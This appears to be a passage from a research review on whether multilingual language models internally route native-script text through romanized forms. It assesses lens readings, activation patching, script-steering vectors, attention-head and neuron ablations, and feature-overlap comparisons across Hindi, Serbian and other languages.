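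For most Indian languages, the plain logit lens matched the final prediction less than 2% of the time in layers 0 to 15. Indic-TunedLens matched it 11% of the time for Telugu and 10% for Gujarati at layer 1, and 3% to 6% for Indian languages between layers 5 and 20. On a Hindi question about monopolies, a tuned lens designed for English-centric models favored English tokens, while Indic-TunedLens increasingly showed meaningful Hindi. Panchal and colleagues conclude that the information for Indian languages is present but the older lenses decode it badly.

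These results show that changing the map a lens uses can change the language of its readings. They are weaker evidence about what the model represents, because the test scores the lens on how well it predicts the final output, which is also what it was trained to do. A lens that skipped a romanized stage would therefore score better than one that showed it.

The early matches need particular caution because they were more frequent at layer 1 than in the middle layers, which would be odd if they reflected meaning as it built up. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input. If Sarvam-1 is similar, some of its early matches may be common tokens that the lens favors regardless of the input.

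### The Jacobian lens and English words on a Chinese prompt

Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to measure what an internal vector tends to make the model say, instead of training a map to predict the output. They calculate how a tiny change to the vector at layer l would change the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. They then average the result over many positions and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each:

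Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

pₗ = softmax(U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The matrix Jₗ stands in for all the layers after l. If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the ordinary logit lens.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of 小 (small), and it answered 大 (big). In the intermediate layers, the Jacobian lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese".

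To test whether these directions affected the answer, the researchers swapped the vector's components along the directions for "big" and "long", did the same for "bigger" and "longer", and left the rest of the vector unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 大 (big) to 长 (long). The researchers suggest that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'" in its intermediate layers and separately represents the language it has to answer in.

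The swap is much stronger evidence than the reading alone because it shows that the model uses those directions, but they may not represent English words. Each direction gets its name from a token in the vocabulary. If English and Chinese share a single representation of bigness, a lens can label it "big", and swapping it for the representation of length will still change the Chinese answer.

The plain logit lens also showed "big" or "large" on this prompt, so the English words don't come only from the averaging. The name of a direction could still depend on the texts used to compute the average.

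### One vector, two languages

He and colleagues tested that possibility. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses on English, Chinese and German text, then decoded the same vectors with different lenses, so the model's computation was identical in every comparison. They used 80 prompts and four layers from each of two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

The following table shows how often two lenses had different top tokens:

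| Model | Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Prompts with different top tokens, from the earliest to the latest layer tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 100 | 80%, 66%, 51%, 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 300 | 79%, 61%, 54%, 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 100 | 80%, 78%, 50%, 29% |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 100 | 100%, 85%, 66%, 64% |
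| Ministral-3-8B | English and English | 100 | 8%, 1%, 1%, 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Chinese and Chinese | 100 | 10%, 6%, 2%, 5% |

The last two rows are controls, for which He and colleagues fitted a second lens on new texts in the same language. The top token rarely changed, so the choice of individual texts can't explain the large differences between the English and Chinese lenses.

The apparent script also changed with the lens. For each Qwen prompt, the researchers identified the script that appeared most often across the tested layers. On 39 of the 80 prompts, this script was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. A researcher with only one of these lenses might have concluded that the model worked in that lens's language.

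This split was less frequent when each lens was fitted on 300 texts, so part of it may come from fitting a lens on very little text. The top tokens still differed about as often as before. The repeated fits within one language used Ministral, so they don't show how much the script count on Qwen varies by chance. But prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns that both languages write the same way showed no split, as one would expect if the language of the fitting text caused the split.

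The two lenses often relied on the same underlying information. To measure this, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, so that different tokens can share features:

row for a token ≈ average row + Σ (amount of feature i × direction of feature i)

A feature's contribution to a token's score is its amount in that row multiplied by how strongly the decoded vector points in the feature's direction. The researchers call the feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, the dominant feature.

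When a Chinese prompt asked for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B showed "London" and the Chinese lens showed 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. The same feature was dominant in both scores. This was true in 44% of all Qwen cases where the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens, and in 60% to 61% of such cases for Ministral.

He and colleagues also found overlap across the full lists of feature contributions, which they compared using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two lists have the same proportions. It averaged about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, 0.98 to 0.99 between repeated fits in one language, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same kind of task. The language used to fit a lens therefore changes how much each feature contributes, but much of the content stays the same.

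The two-number example shows how this might happen. Suppose a lens is fitted on Devanagari text, where a "ka" sound usually leads to Devanagari output, and so it adds half of the sound number to the script number. It turns the state (3, 0) into (3, 1.5) before decoding. The scores become 2.7 for "ka" and 4.2 for "क", so this lens shows Devanagari for a state that the plain lens decodes as Latin.

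Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain which directions survive the averaging. The effect of a direction in the averaged lens is the product of three quantities:

effect = size × consistency across positions × consistency across contexts

The two consistency terms range from 0 to 1, so a direction counts for little if its effects point different ways in different texts and partly cancel. Suppose one direction leads to English words in English text and Chinese words in Chinese text. Averaging over a single language would preserve that language's effect, while averaging over both would weaken the difference and leave more of what the two effects share. This would explain He and colleagues' results, although Ostrow and colleagues did not test lenses fitted on different languages.

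The theory also suggests that the Jacobian lens is poorly suited to finding romanized pieces, because it favors information that stays steady over many tokens, such as a document's topic. A piece like "aza" matters for only a step or two, so failing to find it with this lens would be weak evidence against a romanized stage.

None of this directly overturns the counts in *RomanLens*, because Saji and colleagues used the plain logit lens, which isn't fitted to any text and so can't pick up a language bias from it. More generally, though, the language of a token doesn't establish the language of the computation behind it. The cross-language comparisons by He and colleagues don't isolate the effect of script, because the language also changes in every one. A closer test would fit one lens on Hindi text in Devanagari and another on the same text in Latin letters, then apply both to the same vectors.

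## Experiments that alter activations or switch the output script

Researchers have to change a model's activations to find out whether it uses what a lens shows. Saji and colleagues did this for romanized input, and Gurgurov and colleagues did it for the choice of output script.

### Concepts from native and romanized prompts

Saji and colleagues took their method from *Separating Tongue from Thought*, in which Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model represents a word's meaning separately from its language.

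In their first experiment, one prompt asks Llama-2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asks it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the vector at the last position of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time:

| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬, "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "limone", "lemon" in Italian |
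| 17 to 31 | "libro", "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied vector contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the word "book". At this position, the model determines the output language before the concept.

They then moved the patch to the last token of the word to be translated, and overwrote that position in a chosen layer and every later one. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", combining the concept from one prompt with the output language of the other. Patches that started later had little effect because information about the word had already reached the end of the prompt.

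Finally, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over prompts in several languages. This raised the probability of the right Chinese word, and it did the same in five other models, including Llama-2 70B and the multilingual Aya-23 8B. If each vector mixed meaning with language, the model should not have been able to use the average.

Saji and colleagues adapted this method to compare scripts. They asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B to translate a word from Malayalam into Italian, and patched in vectors taken from a Hindi-to-Italian prompt for a different concept. The Hindi word was written in Devanagari in one run and in Latin letters in the other. If the Malayalam word means "sun" and the Hindi word means "elephant", a successful patch makes the model answer "elefante". They also ran a version that averaged over several Indian languages to reduce the influence of any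 one script.

For each starting layer, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the Italian word for the patched concept or a synonym. This gave one curve for native prompts and one for romanized prompts, each based on 200 samples. They compared the curves using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence was below 0.01 in both versions of the experiment. For scale, an event with a probability of 0.60 in one case and 0.53 in the other gives a divergence of about 0.01. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned each curve across layers into a distribution. If they rescaled each curve to sum to one, the divergence compares only the curves' shapes, and it would be zero even if the romanized curve were half as high as the other at every layer. They do describe the plotted curves as remarkably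 similar.

The result suggests that Gemma extracts the meaning of simple Hindi words about as well from romanized text as from Devanagari. It doesn't test whether the model goes through a romanized form when writing Devanagari, because the answers are in Italian. The patch also changes the vectors at the input word, whereas the lens showed romanized pieces at the positions where the model was generating its answer. A model with script-neutral concepts and no romanized step would produce the same curves.

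*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual way of scoring these experiments can count a wrong word as correct because its first token is right. For example, "organ" and "organizer" may start with the same token. Saji and colleagues' score has this weakness, since it counts any beginning of the right word as correct.

Körner and colleagues counted only complete words, using 26 training checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. Patching in concepts averaged over other languages still matched or beat ordinary translation for most language pairs. The output languages were English, Russian and Chinese, so shared concepts can also lead to non-Latin output. A manual check showed that some apparent improvements had other causes, such as the model choosing a different sense of an ambiguous word. The study did not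 include romanized input.

### Telling scripts apart in the activations

In their study of the output script, Gurgurov and colleagues first examined where in a model native and romanized text become distinguishable. They used 900 sentence pairs in Hindi and Arabic, each containing the same sentence in its native script and in Latin letters. At each layer, they averaged the vectors over all positions in a sentence and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the script.

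In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to near perfect in the late ones, while the cosine similarity between the two versions of a sentence fell with depth. The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between two groups with the spread within each, peaked in the later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that the scripts become separable mainly in the upper layers. That would fit a model that discards the input script and selects an output script near the end.

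The probe's near-chance accuracy in the early layers is hard to accept. A Devanagari sentence and its romanized version share almost no tokens, and each token enters the model as its own vector, so the scripts should be easy to tell apart from the start. In the two Aya-Expanse models, the probe was indeed accurate in most layers. The researchers attribute this accuracy to overfitting, but overfitting raises accuracy only on the training sentences and tends to lower it on new ones.

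A simpler explanation is that all of these models contain script information early on and the probe failed to detect it in Llama. For example, the early vectors may be too small for the probe's settings, or one large component common to all sentences may dominate the average. Until someone checks this, the probe is weak evidence that Llama's early layers treat the scripts alike.

In *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*, Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) got a different result with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Whisper has an encoder that processes sound and a decoder that writes text. Their probe could separate Cyrillic from Latin Serbian, and Traditional from Simplified Chinese, in every decoder layer, including the first. However, they made the task easier by putting a short prompt in the desired script before each transcription.

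### Steering the output script

Gurgurov and colleagues used the same sentence pairs to build steering vectors. For each layer l, they subtracted the average native-script vector from the average Latin-script vector and scaled the result to length one:

vₗ = (m_Latin − m_native) / ‖m_Latin − m_native‖

hₗ ← hₗ + α·vₗ

Here α sets the strength of the push. A positive α pushes the output towards Latin script, and a negative α towards native script. The researchers applied the push at every layer at once, using each layer's own vector.

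Sentence pairs in one language are a good basis for a script vector. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, notes that Hindi and English also differ in script (Devanagari and Latin), so a vector derived from comparing them might only control script even if it seems to control language. The study used Spanish, which shares a script with English, as a check. Gurgurov and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing sentences in the same language, Hindi or Arabic, written in different scripts.

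They tested the vectors on 70 prompts not used to build them, and had an automatic classifier identify the script of each 60-token answer. At a strength of 0.25, Llama-3.1-8B switched scripts at a high rate in both directions. At lower strengths, switching from Latin to native script was nearly perfect, while switching to Latin was less reliable. In one example, the model answered a Devanagari question about time management with sensible advice in romanized Hindi, beginning "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal" ("your time management skills").

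To see whether the effect was specific to Hindi and Arabic, the researchers averaged the two vectors and applied the average to nine other languages in non-Latin scripts and nine in Latin script. Pushing the output towards Latin script usually worked, including for Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and East Asian scripts. Pushing it away from Latin script led to various scripts, with some Polish answers drifting into Cyrillic, some Indonesian ones into Thai and some French ones into Arabic script.

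Gurgurov and colleagues infer that the vector encodes a coarse distinction between Latin and all other scripts, but the way they built it makes this result likely. Averaging the Hindi and Arabic vectors keeps what they share, which is Latin script at one end, and weakens whatever separates Devanagari from Arabic script. The averaged vector therefore leads to Latin script in one direction and a mixture of scripts in the other. A vector built the same way around Cyrillic might show the same pattern, with Cyrillic in place of Latin.

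Two languages are also a small basis for a general claim, as the researchers acknowledge, and both have well-established informal romanizations. More importantly, both script pairs include Latin, so the experiment never compares two non-Latin scripts. Hindi and Urdu, whose standard scripts are both non-Latin, could provide that comparison.

Shim and colleagues tested Cyrillic as well as Latin as an output script. They built a romanization vector from Serbian and applied it to Whisper's transcriptions of other languages. The Latin output matched a reference romanization with a character-level similarity of 69% for Hindi and 67% for Russian. Their attempts to produce Cyrillic were less successful for most languages, with Italian the best at 43%. This suggests that switching Whisper's output to Cyrillic is possible but harder than switching it to Latin. Shim and colleagues attribute the difference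 to Whisper's training data, most of which is in Latin script.

The steered model's romanized transcriptions often followed pronunciation instead of spelling. The Japanese character は usually stands for "ha", but as a grammatical particle it is pronounced "wa", and the model wrote "wa". This shows that a model can produce Latin text without converting a native spelling letter by letter, though the result is less surprising in a model that takes audio as input than in a text model.

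### Attention heads that switch the script

Steering shows that adding a vector can change the output script, but not which parts of the model normally determine it. To find those parts, Gurgurov and colleagues patched individual attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text and add the result to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers.

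They ran the model on 50 pairs of native and romanized prompts and saved every head's activation at the last position. They then reran one prompt of each pair, replacing a single head's activation with the one from the other script. To measure the effect, they used the script margin:

m = log Σ exp(z_t) over native-script tokens − log Σ exp(z_t) over Latin-script tokens

The score z_t is the logit of token t, and a token's first character determines which sum it belongs to. The margin is the logarithm of the odds that the next token is in native script instead of Latin. The effect of a head, Δm, is the margin with the patch minus the margin without it. A Δm of 2 multiplies the odds of native script by about 7.4. Tokens that hold only part of a character belong to neither sum, so the measure can miss some native-script output.

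When the researchers patched native-script activations into romanized prompts, a few heads had effects of around 2 and most had almost none. The five strongest heads were in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30 (two in layer 30). These layers are close to where Qian and Scherrer's patching began to switch the same model to a specific language other than English, at about layer 24. Patching in the other direction revealed no comparable group, only many effects of 0.3 or less.

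The researchers then patched all five heads together while the model answered the 70 test prompts. They replaced the activations either for the first generated token only or for every token:

| Switch | First token only | Every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Neither five randomly chosen heads nor the five lowest-ranked ones switched any answers. Most smaller subsets of the top five also failed. These results suggest that all five top heads are needed for the full effect, although the researchers call the group "compact but redundant".

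The heads found with Hindi largely overlapped with those found with Arabic. The researchers also tested the heads on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, with ten questions per language, and most outputs switched script. For each language, they patched in activations from that language's own prompts. The test therefore shows that the same heads matter across languages, but each head may still carry information specific to one script, such as Devanagari or Cyrillic.

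Their examples also show some failures. A Thai answer did not switch to Latin script, and a Greek answer that did switch contained invented words such as "traditikies", apparently built on the English "traditional". When asked in Marathi for a story, the model wrote it in Marathi without the patch but in romanized Hindi with it.

The Marathi example fits poorly with the idea that native-script output depends on a romanized form of the same language. The model can write Marathi in Devanagari, but when pushed towards Latin letters it wrote Hindi. This is only one example, and the model may still use small romanized pieces of Marathi internally without being able to write a whole romanized answer.

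Results were weaker in some larger models, especially Llama-3.1-70B. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the choice of script over more heads than the ten tested. The evidence for a small group of heads is therefore strongest in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Whether Latin is the default

Patching replaces one signal with another. To remove the signal instead, Gurgurov and colleagues set the output of the top ten heads to zero throughout generation. With native-script prompts, 20% of the answers switched to Latin script, while none of the answers to Latin-script prompts switched to native script. They interpret this as evidence that Latin is the model's "fallback substrate", the script it outputs when the native-script signal is missing.

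The difference between the two directions is unlikely to be chance, since 14 of 70 answers (20%) switched script in one direction and none did in the other. But the remaining 80% stayed in native script. If native script depended mainly on these heads, silencing them should have changed most answers. The researchers acknowledge that other pathways can compensate.

The absence of switches from Latin to native script is also weak evidence, because the strongest of the ten heads promote native script. There is no reason to expect that silencing them would turn Latin output into Devanagari. A fair comparison would silence the parts of the model that promote Latin, but the patching experiment found no small group of heads that do this.

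It is also unclear whether the 14 switched answers were in romanized Hindi or English, because a test that checks only the script counts both. If they were in English, they would suggest that English is the fallback and would be little evidence about romanization. The published examples of romanized answers come from steering and patching, not from silencing heads.

A default may also just reflect what the model has seen most often. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) silenced neurons associated with widely used languages, one language at a time, and the models fell back to the next most probable language. Most of Llama-3.1's training text is English, so a weaker native-script signal would often leave English, or Latin script more generally, as the most likely output. This would happen whether or not the model used Latin letters as an intermediate form.

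A model with altered activations can also fall back on a non-Latin script. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) silenced a thousand neurons that appear to move a model's internal state towards the output language. Many answers became gibberish, but some were coherent and in a related language, such as English for an Italian question or Chinese for a Japanese one.

The asymmetry between the scripts also fits a model that represents sound first and adds a script later. In the earlier two-number example, "ka" was the top token for the state (3, 0) until a later layer added a signal for Devanagari. Heads that add such a signal would look like a compact switch for native script. Latin would need no switch, so it would seem to be the model's default even though the model never forms a Latin spelling.

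### Damage to native-script neurons

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) altered neurons instead of attention heads. They identified neurons associated with Hindi and split them into those active only for Devanagari text and those active for both Devanagari and romanized text. They then replaced one group's activations with its average activations on English text.

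They measured the effect with perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text less predictable. The table gives perplexity with the replacement, divided by normal perplexity:

| Model | Neurons active only for Devanagari | Neurons active for both scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.74 | 1.06 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 2.23 |

Verma and colleagues found that many outputs had switched to fluent English, which is easier for the models to predict, so the values below 1 are not improvements. Some outputs switched to Bengali, which has its own script, and the researchers link these to the large rise in Llama-3-8B. Because the replacement activations came from English, the switch to English doesn't show what the models would do by default.

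Replacing the neurons active in both scripts barely affected the two Llama models but more than doubled perplexity in Gemma-2-2B, so Gemma seems to need some of them. But these neurons could encode vocabulary or grammar, and the replacement removed everything they represent about Hindi, not only a possible romanized form. Verma and colleagues did not alter the neurons active only for romanized Hindi, which would have been closer to a test of latent romanization.

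Another experiment silenced neurons that stayed associated with a language even when the words in each sentence were shuffled. Hindi perplexity rose to 2.8 times its normal value in Llama-3.2-1B and 4.3 times in Llama-3-8B. Latin letters also appeared inside Devanagari words, as in "किरायedarों", a corrupted form of किरायेदारों (*kirayedaron*, "tenants"), where "edar" spells exactly the sounds missing from the Devanagari. Silencing random neurons did not mix scripts within words.

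This is one of the most suggestive results for a romanized form, because the model lost part of a native spelling and filled in the matching Latin letters. No English word explains "edar". Most of the other published examples are easier to explain because they involve names or English words that the model has often seen in Latin letters, such as "लockwood" for Lockwood and "पेpers" for "papers".

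In Gemma-2-2B, the mixtures also included Cyrillic and Arabic letters in Hindi sentences and Thai letters in a Chinese one, which one would not expect from a romanized step. One would also expect "Edar" from a model that still had the sound of the word but had lost part of the signal for Devanagari.

### The missing removal experiment

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, removes the romanized component from a model while it writes native script. Removing it should make the native output worse if latent romanization is a step in the computation, but should make little difference if the romanization is only a by-product of decoding.

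It is difficult to remove the Latin spelling without also removing the sound. The unembedding matrix's rows for a romanized piece, such as "ka", and the correct native token, such as "क", probably overlap because both tokens represent the same sound. In the two-number example, the imaginary model has no romanized step, but removing the whole "ka" direction from the state (3, 0) still lowers the later score for "क" from 4.7 to 2.7.

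A better test would remove only the part of u that does not overlap with n:

d = u − ((u · n) / (n · n)) n

h′ = h − ((h · d) / (d · d)) d

The first line removes the native token's direction from the Latin token's direction. The second removes what remains of the Latin direction from the state h. In the example, this lowers the score for "ka" but leaves the later score for "क" at 4.7. A model that uses the Latin spelling to choose the native token should behave differently, because its later layers would lose information they need.

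The test would need to cover many words and the layers in which romanized pieces appear. Since any removal may do some damage, researchers could also remove pieces of unrelated romanized words for comparison. They could also compare steps at which the lens shows a romanized piece with steps at which it doesn't. If romanization matters to the computation, the damage should be greatest when the removed piece matches the word and the lens shows it clearly.

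If the native output survived, a romanized step would not be fully ruled out, because the model might recover the missing information from elsewhere, as Llama-3.1-8B may have done when it lost ten attention heads. To help test for such a step, researchers could wait until the lens shows "aza" as the model writes "darwaza", then replace the "aza" component with the one for a different ending, such as "iya". If the model converts a romanized form into Devanagari, the next signs should change to spell the new ending. The replacement would again have to leave out the parts that overlap with the native tokens, because those parts could change the output directly.

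## Comparisons of the neurons and features active in each script

Two 2026 studies compared which parts of a model are active when it reads the same sentence in two scripts, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Verma and colleagues report that native and romanized text activate "near-disjoint" sets of units. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, reports that a Serbian sentence activates largely the same features in Latin script as in Cyrillic.

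Both papers can be right, because Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that are active mainly for particular languages.

### Selecting language-associated units

Verma and colleagues examined two kinds of unit: individual neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. They selected units by activation entropy, a measure from *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). For each unit, the method records p, the share of tokens in each language on which the unit is active, meaning that its value is above zero. It then rescales these shares to sum to one and calculates their entropy:

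qₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ pⱼ

H = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

The entropy H is zero if the unit is active for only one language, and highest if it is equally active for all of them. The following neurons are invented:

| Neuron | English tokens | Hindi tokens | Russian tokens | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 60% | 6% | 0.57 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |
| C | 60% | 6% | 6% | 0.57 |
| D | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0 |

A counts as a Hindi neuron and C as an English one. B does not count as a neuron for any language, although it is as active on Hindi as A. D has the lowest entropy but is active too rarely to qualify.

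Verma and colleagues discarded neurons whose activation share never exceeded the 95th percentile of all shares, then kept the 1% with the lowest entropy. This kind of cutoff can be high. When *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the metric to programming languages, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B had to be active on more than 55% of the tokens in at least one language. For sparse-autoencoder features, Verma and colleagues required activity on at least 10% of the tokens and in 98% of the text examples in some language. A feature for the concept of a door, or for the letters "aza", could not meet this requirement, since most sentences contain neither.

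Such rules select few units. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) adapted the metric to sparse-autoencoder features and found 540 language-specific ones among about two million in Llama-3.2-1B. Verma and colleagues used somewhat looser settings and included units shared by up to three languages, but they still studied a small fraction of the model.

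Activation entropy also misses some neurons that distinguish languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes four activation patterns among neurons specific to one language. The metric detects only neurons that switch on for their language, not, for example, those whose values become negative.

### Native and romanized text

Verma and colleagues used FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences. Nine of their languages have non-Latin scripts: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean. They romanized these with ICU, a software library from the Unicode Consortium, and made a second version without diacritics (marks such as the line in "ā"). English and Spanish served as Latin-script comparisons. They ran the whole selection separately on each version of the text and compared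 the resulting sets using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If 100 units are active for Hindi in Devanagari and 100 for Hindi in Latin script, and 40 are the same, the similarity is 40/160, or 0.25. Jaccard values therefore look lower than the share of each script's units that are also active in the other, which is 40% here.

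The similarity between native and romanized sets was typically below 0.3. It was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, so if the sets were of equal size, they shared about 20% and 40% of their units, respectively. "Near-disjoint" describes the smaller model reasonably well but is an exaggeration for the larger one. Both overlaps are far greater than chance would produce, since two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons have a similarity of about 0.005.

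Overlap stayed low beyond the first layers, where different tokens make low overlap unavoidable. In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, neuron similarity peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9, while similarity for sparse-autoencoder features stayed low throughout.

An unstable selection method doesn't fully explain this result either. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and selected units again, the new set's similarity to the original was about 0.60. Shuffling preserves the script and the words, so the selected units seem to depend much more on these than on word order.

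Two related languages written in one script may share more of these neurons than one language written in two scripts. In *Language Arithmetics*, which used the same metric on Llama-3.1-8B, Gurgurov and colleagues found 290 neurons common to Swedish and Danish, about three quarters of each language's total, which works out to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.61. Hindi, Chinese and Tibetan had more specialized neurons than the Latin-script languages and shared few with them. The two studies used different texts and settings, so their numbers are only roughly comparable.

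The results for the romanized version without diacritics make it less clear that script is the cause. Removing diacritics changes neither the language nor the script, yet the two romanized versions overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native text. The metric must therefore also be sensitive to spelling, tokenization, or how common such text was in the model's training data.

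Familiarity could explain part of the result, because Llama-3.2-1B translated most of the romanized text poorly, while Llama-3-8B did better and had more overlap. Verma and colleagues argue that it can't explain everything, since the larger model understood romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic. This counts against poor understanding as the only cause, but familiarity could still matter, because a model can understand an unusual spelling and still process it differently.

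### The role of the shared units

Verma and colleagues tested how well each unit's average activity in a language predicted properties of that language, such as its family, syntax and sound system. Few units were selected for both native and romanized text, but those units predicted the properties best. These are properties of whole languages, so the result doesn't show that the units represent the sound of individual words.

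It is less clear whether models need the shared units to produce text. In the main paper, Verma and colleagues conclude that units unaffected by changes in script or word order are necessary for stable generation. But in an appendix, they conclude that units not tied to a script are not causally important.

In the replacement experiments, Llama barely relied on the neurons shared between scripts, which supports the appendix, while Gemma-2-2B relied on some of them, which supports the main text. Silencing the neurons that remained after word shuffling did damage Llama's Hindi, but those neurons may be tied to Devanagari, because shuffling words doesn't change the script.

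### Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic

Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people commonly use both of its standard scripts. Karne wrote 30 sets of short sentences, each with an original, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence, and prepared each set in English, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. The models were five sizes of Gemma-3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

At three or four layers per model, Karne took the activations at the last token of each sentence and listed every active feature of a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. The following table gives averages over all models and layers:

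| Sentences compared | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Serbian sentence and its paraphrase in the same script | 0.54 |
| Serbian sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, one in each script | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

The baseline of 0.28 matters because some features are active for almost any text. Many sentences also end in a full stop, which looks the same in both scripts, so the last token itself may produce some overlap. Both effects also apply to the unrelated sentences, so only overlap above 0.28 is evidence that the model's features respond to the same content in both scripts.

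The gap in similarity between the same sentence and unrelated ones grew with model size. In the smallest model, the similarity was 0.50 for the same sentence and 0.42 for unrelated ones, a difference of 0.08. In the largest, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21, a difference of 0.44. The rise from 0.50 to 0.65 understates the change because the similarity for unrelated sentences also fell.

Thirty sets are enough to establish a gap as large as that between 0.58 and 0.28, but not to show that changing the script matters less than rewording, where the similarities were 0.58 and 0.54. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences and every layer of Gemma-3-27B. The similarity was 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts, 0.63 between English paraphrases, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. These results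 are stronger evidence that changing the script has the smallest effect.

The values depend on the model and the method. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different set of sparse autoencoders, the similarity between scripts was only 0.48, though still higher than for the other comparisons. When Karne took the maximum activation over all tokens in a sentence, nearly every comparison came out close to 1, and averages over tokens varied erratically between layers. Only the last token's activations cleanly separated related sentences from unrelated ones.

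Even in this favorable case, the scripts aren't interchangeable. Karne also selected features that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatically generated labels described a topic or meaning. At layer 16, these features were inactive for about 21% of the matching Serbian sentences in each script. At layer 53, they were inactive for 34.6% of the sentences in Cyrillic but only 25.6% in Latin.

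This fits the idea that models favor Latin script in their later layers, but it could occur without a romanized step. Karne suggests that training data is the cause, citing an estimate that about 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script. A model trained more often on the Latin spelling may recognize it more reliably.

### How both results can hold

The two ways of counting can lead to opposite conclusions about the same activations. Suppose a sentence activates 22 features in each script, close to the average Karne measured at one layer of Gemma-3-27B. Suppose also that 17 of these are general features active in both scripts, and that the other five are language-associated, with only one active in both.

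| Features counted | Active in both scripts | Active in either script | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 26 | 0.69 |
| Language-associated only | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |

Counting all the features suggests that script makes little difference, while counting only the language-associated ones suggests that it changes almost everything. The example shows that the two studies' results are compatible, but neither study applied both counts to the same text, so the choice of features may not explain the whole difference.

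The kind of romanized text used probably explains some of the difference. Karne objects that Verma and colleagues used "a largely synthetic form a model rarely encounters", which changes both the script and how natural the text is. This describes ICU's output well. For "how are you?", a rule-based converter would typically write *āpa kaisē haiṁ*, whereas a Hindi speaker would type *aap kaise hain*. The description doesn't fit romanized Hindi in general, which made up most of the Hindi messages in the WhatsApp corpus cited in *The Invisible Gap*.

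Karne also produced the Latin Serbian by rule, but those rules give the standard spelling, which a model will have seen in training. For Hindi, a closer equivalent would be text that people romanized themselves, such as the Dakshina sentences. Verma and colleagues used Dakshina only for supplementary analysis because its sentences are not parallel across languages.

The choice of token positions also contributes to the difference in results. Verma and colleagues counted activity over all tokens, including those in the middle of words, where two spellings differ most. Karne measured the last token of a sentence, by which point the model has been able to combine the words into something closer to their overall meaning. Karne's measurements are therefore better suited to finding shared content, and those of Verma and colleagues to finding differences in form.

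### Romanized text and English

Verma and colleagues found almost no overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English. They conclude that romanizing a language doesn't make the model treat it as English. That would be a reason not to equate Latin letters with English in lens readings.

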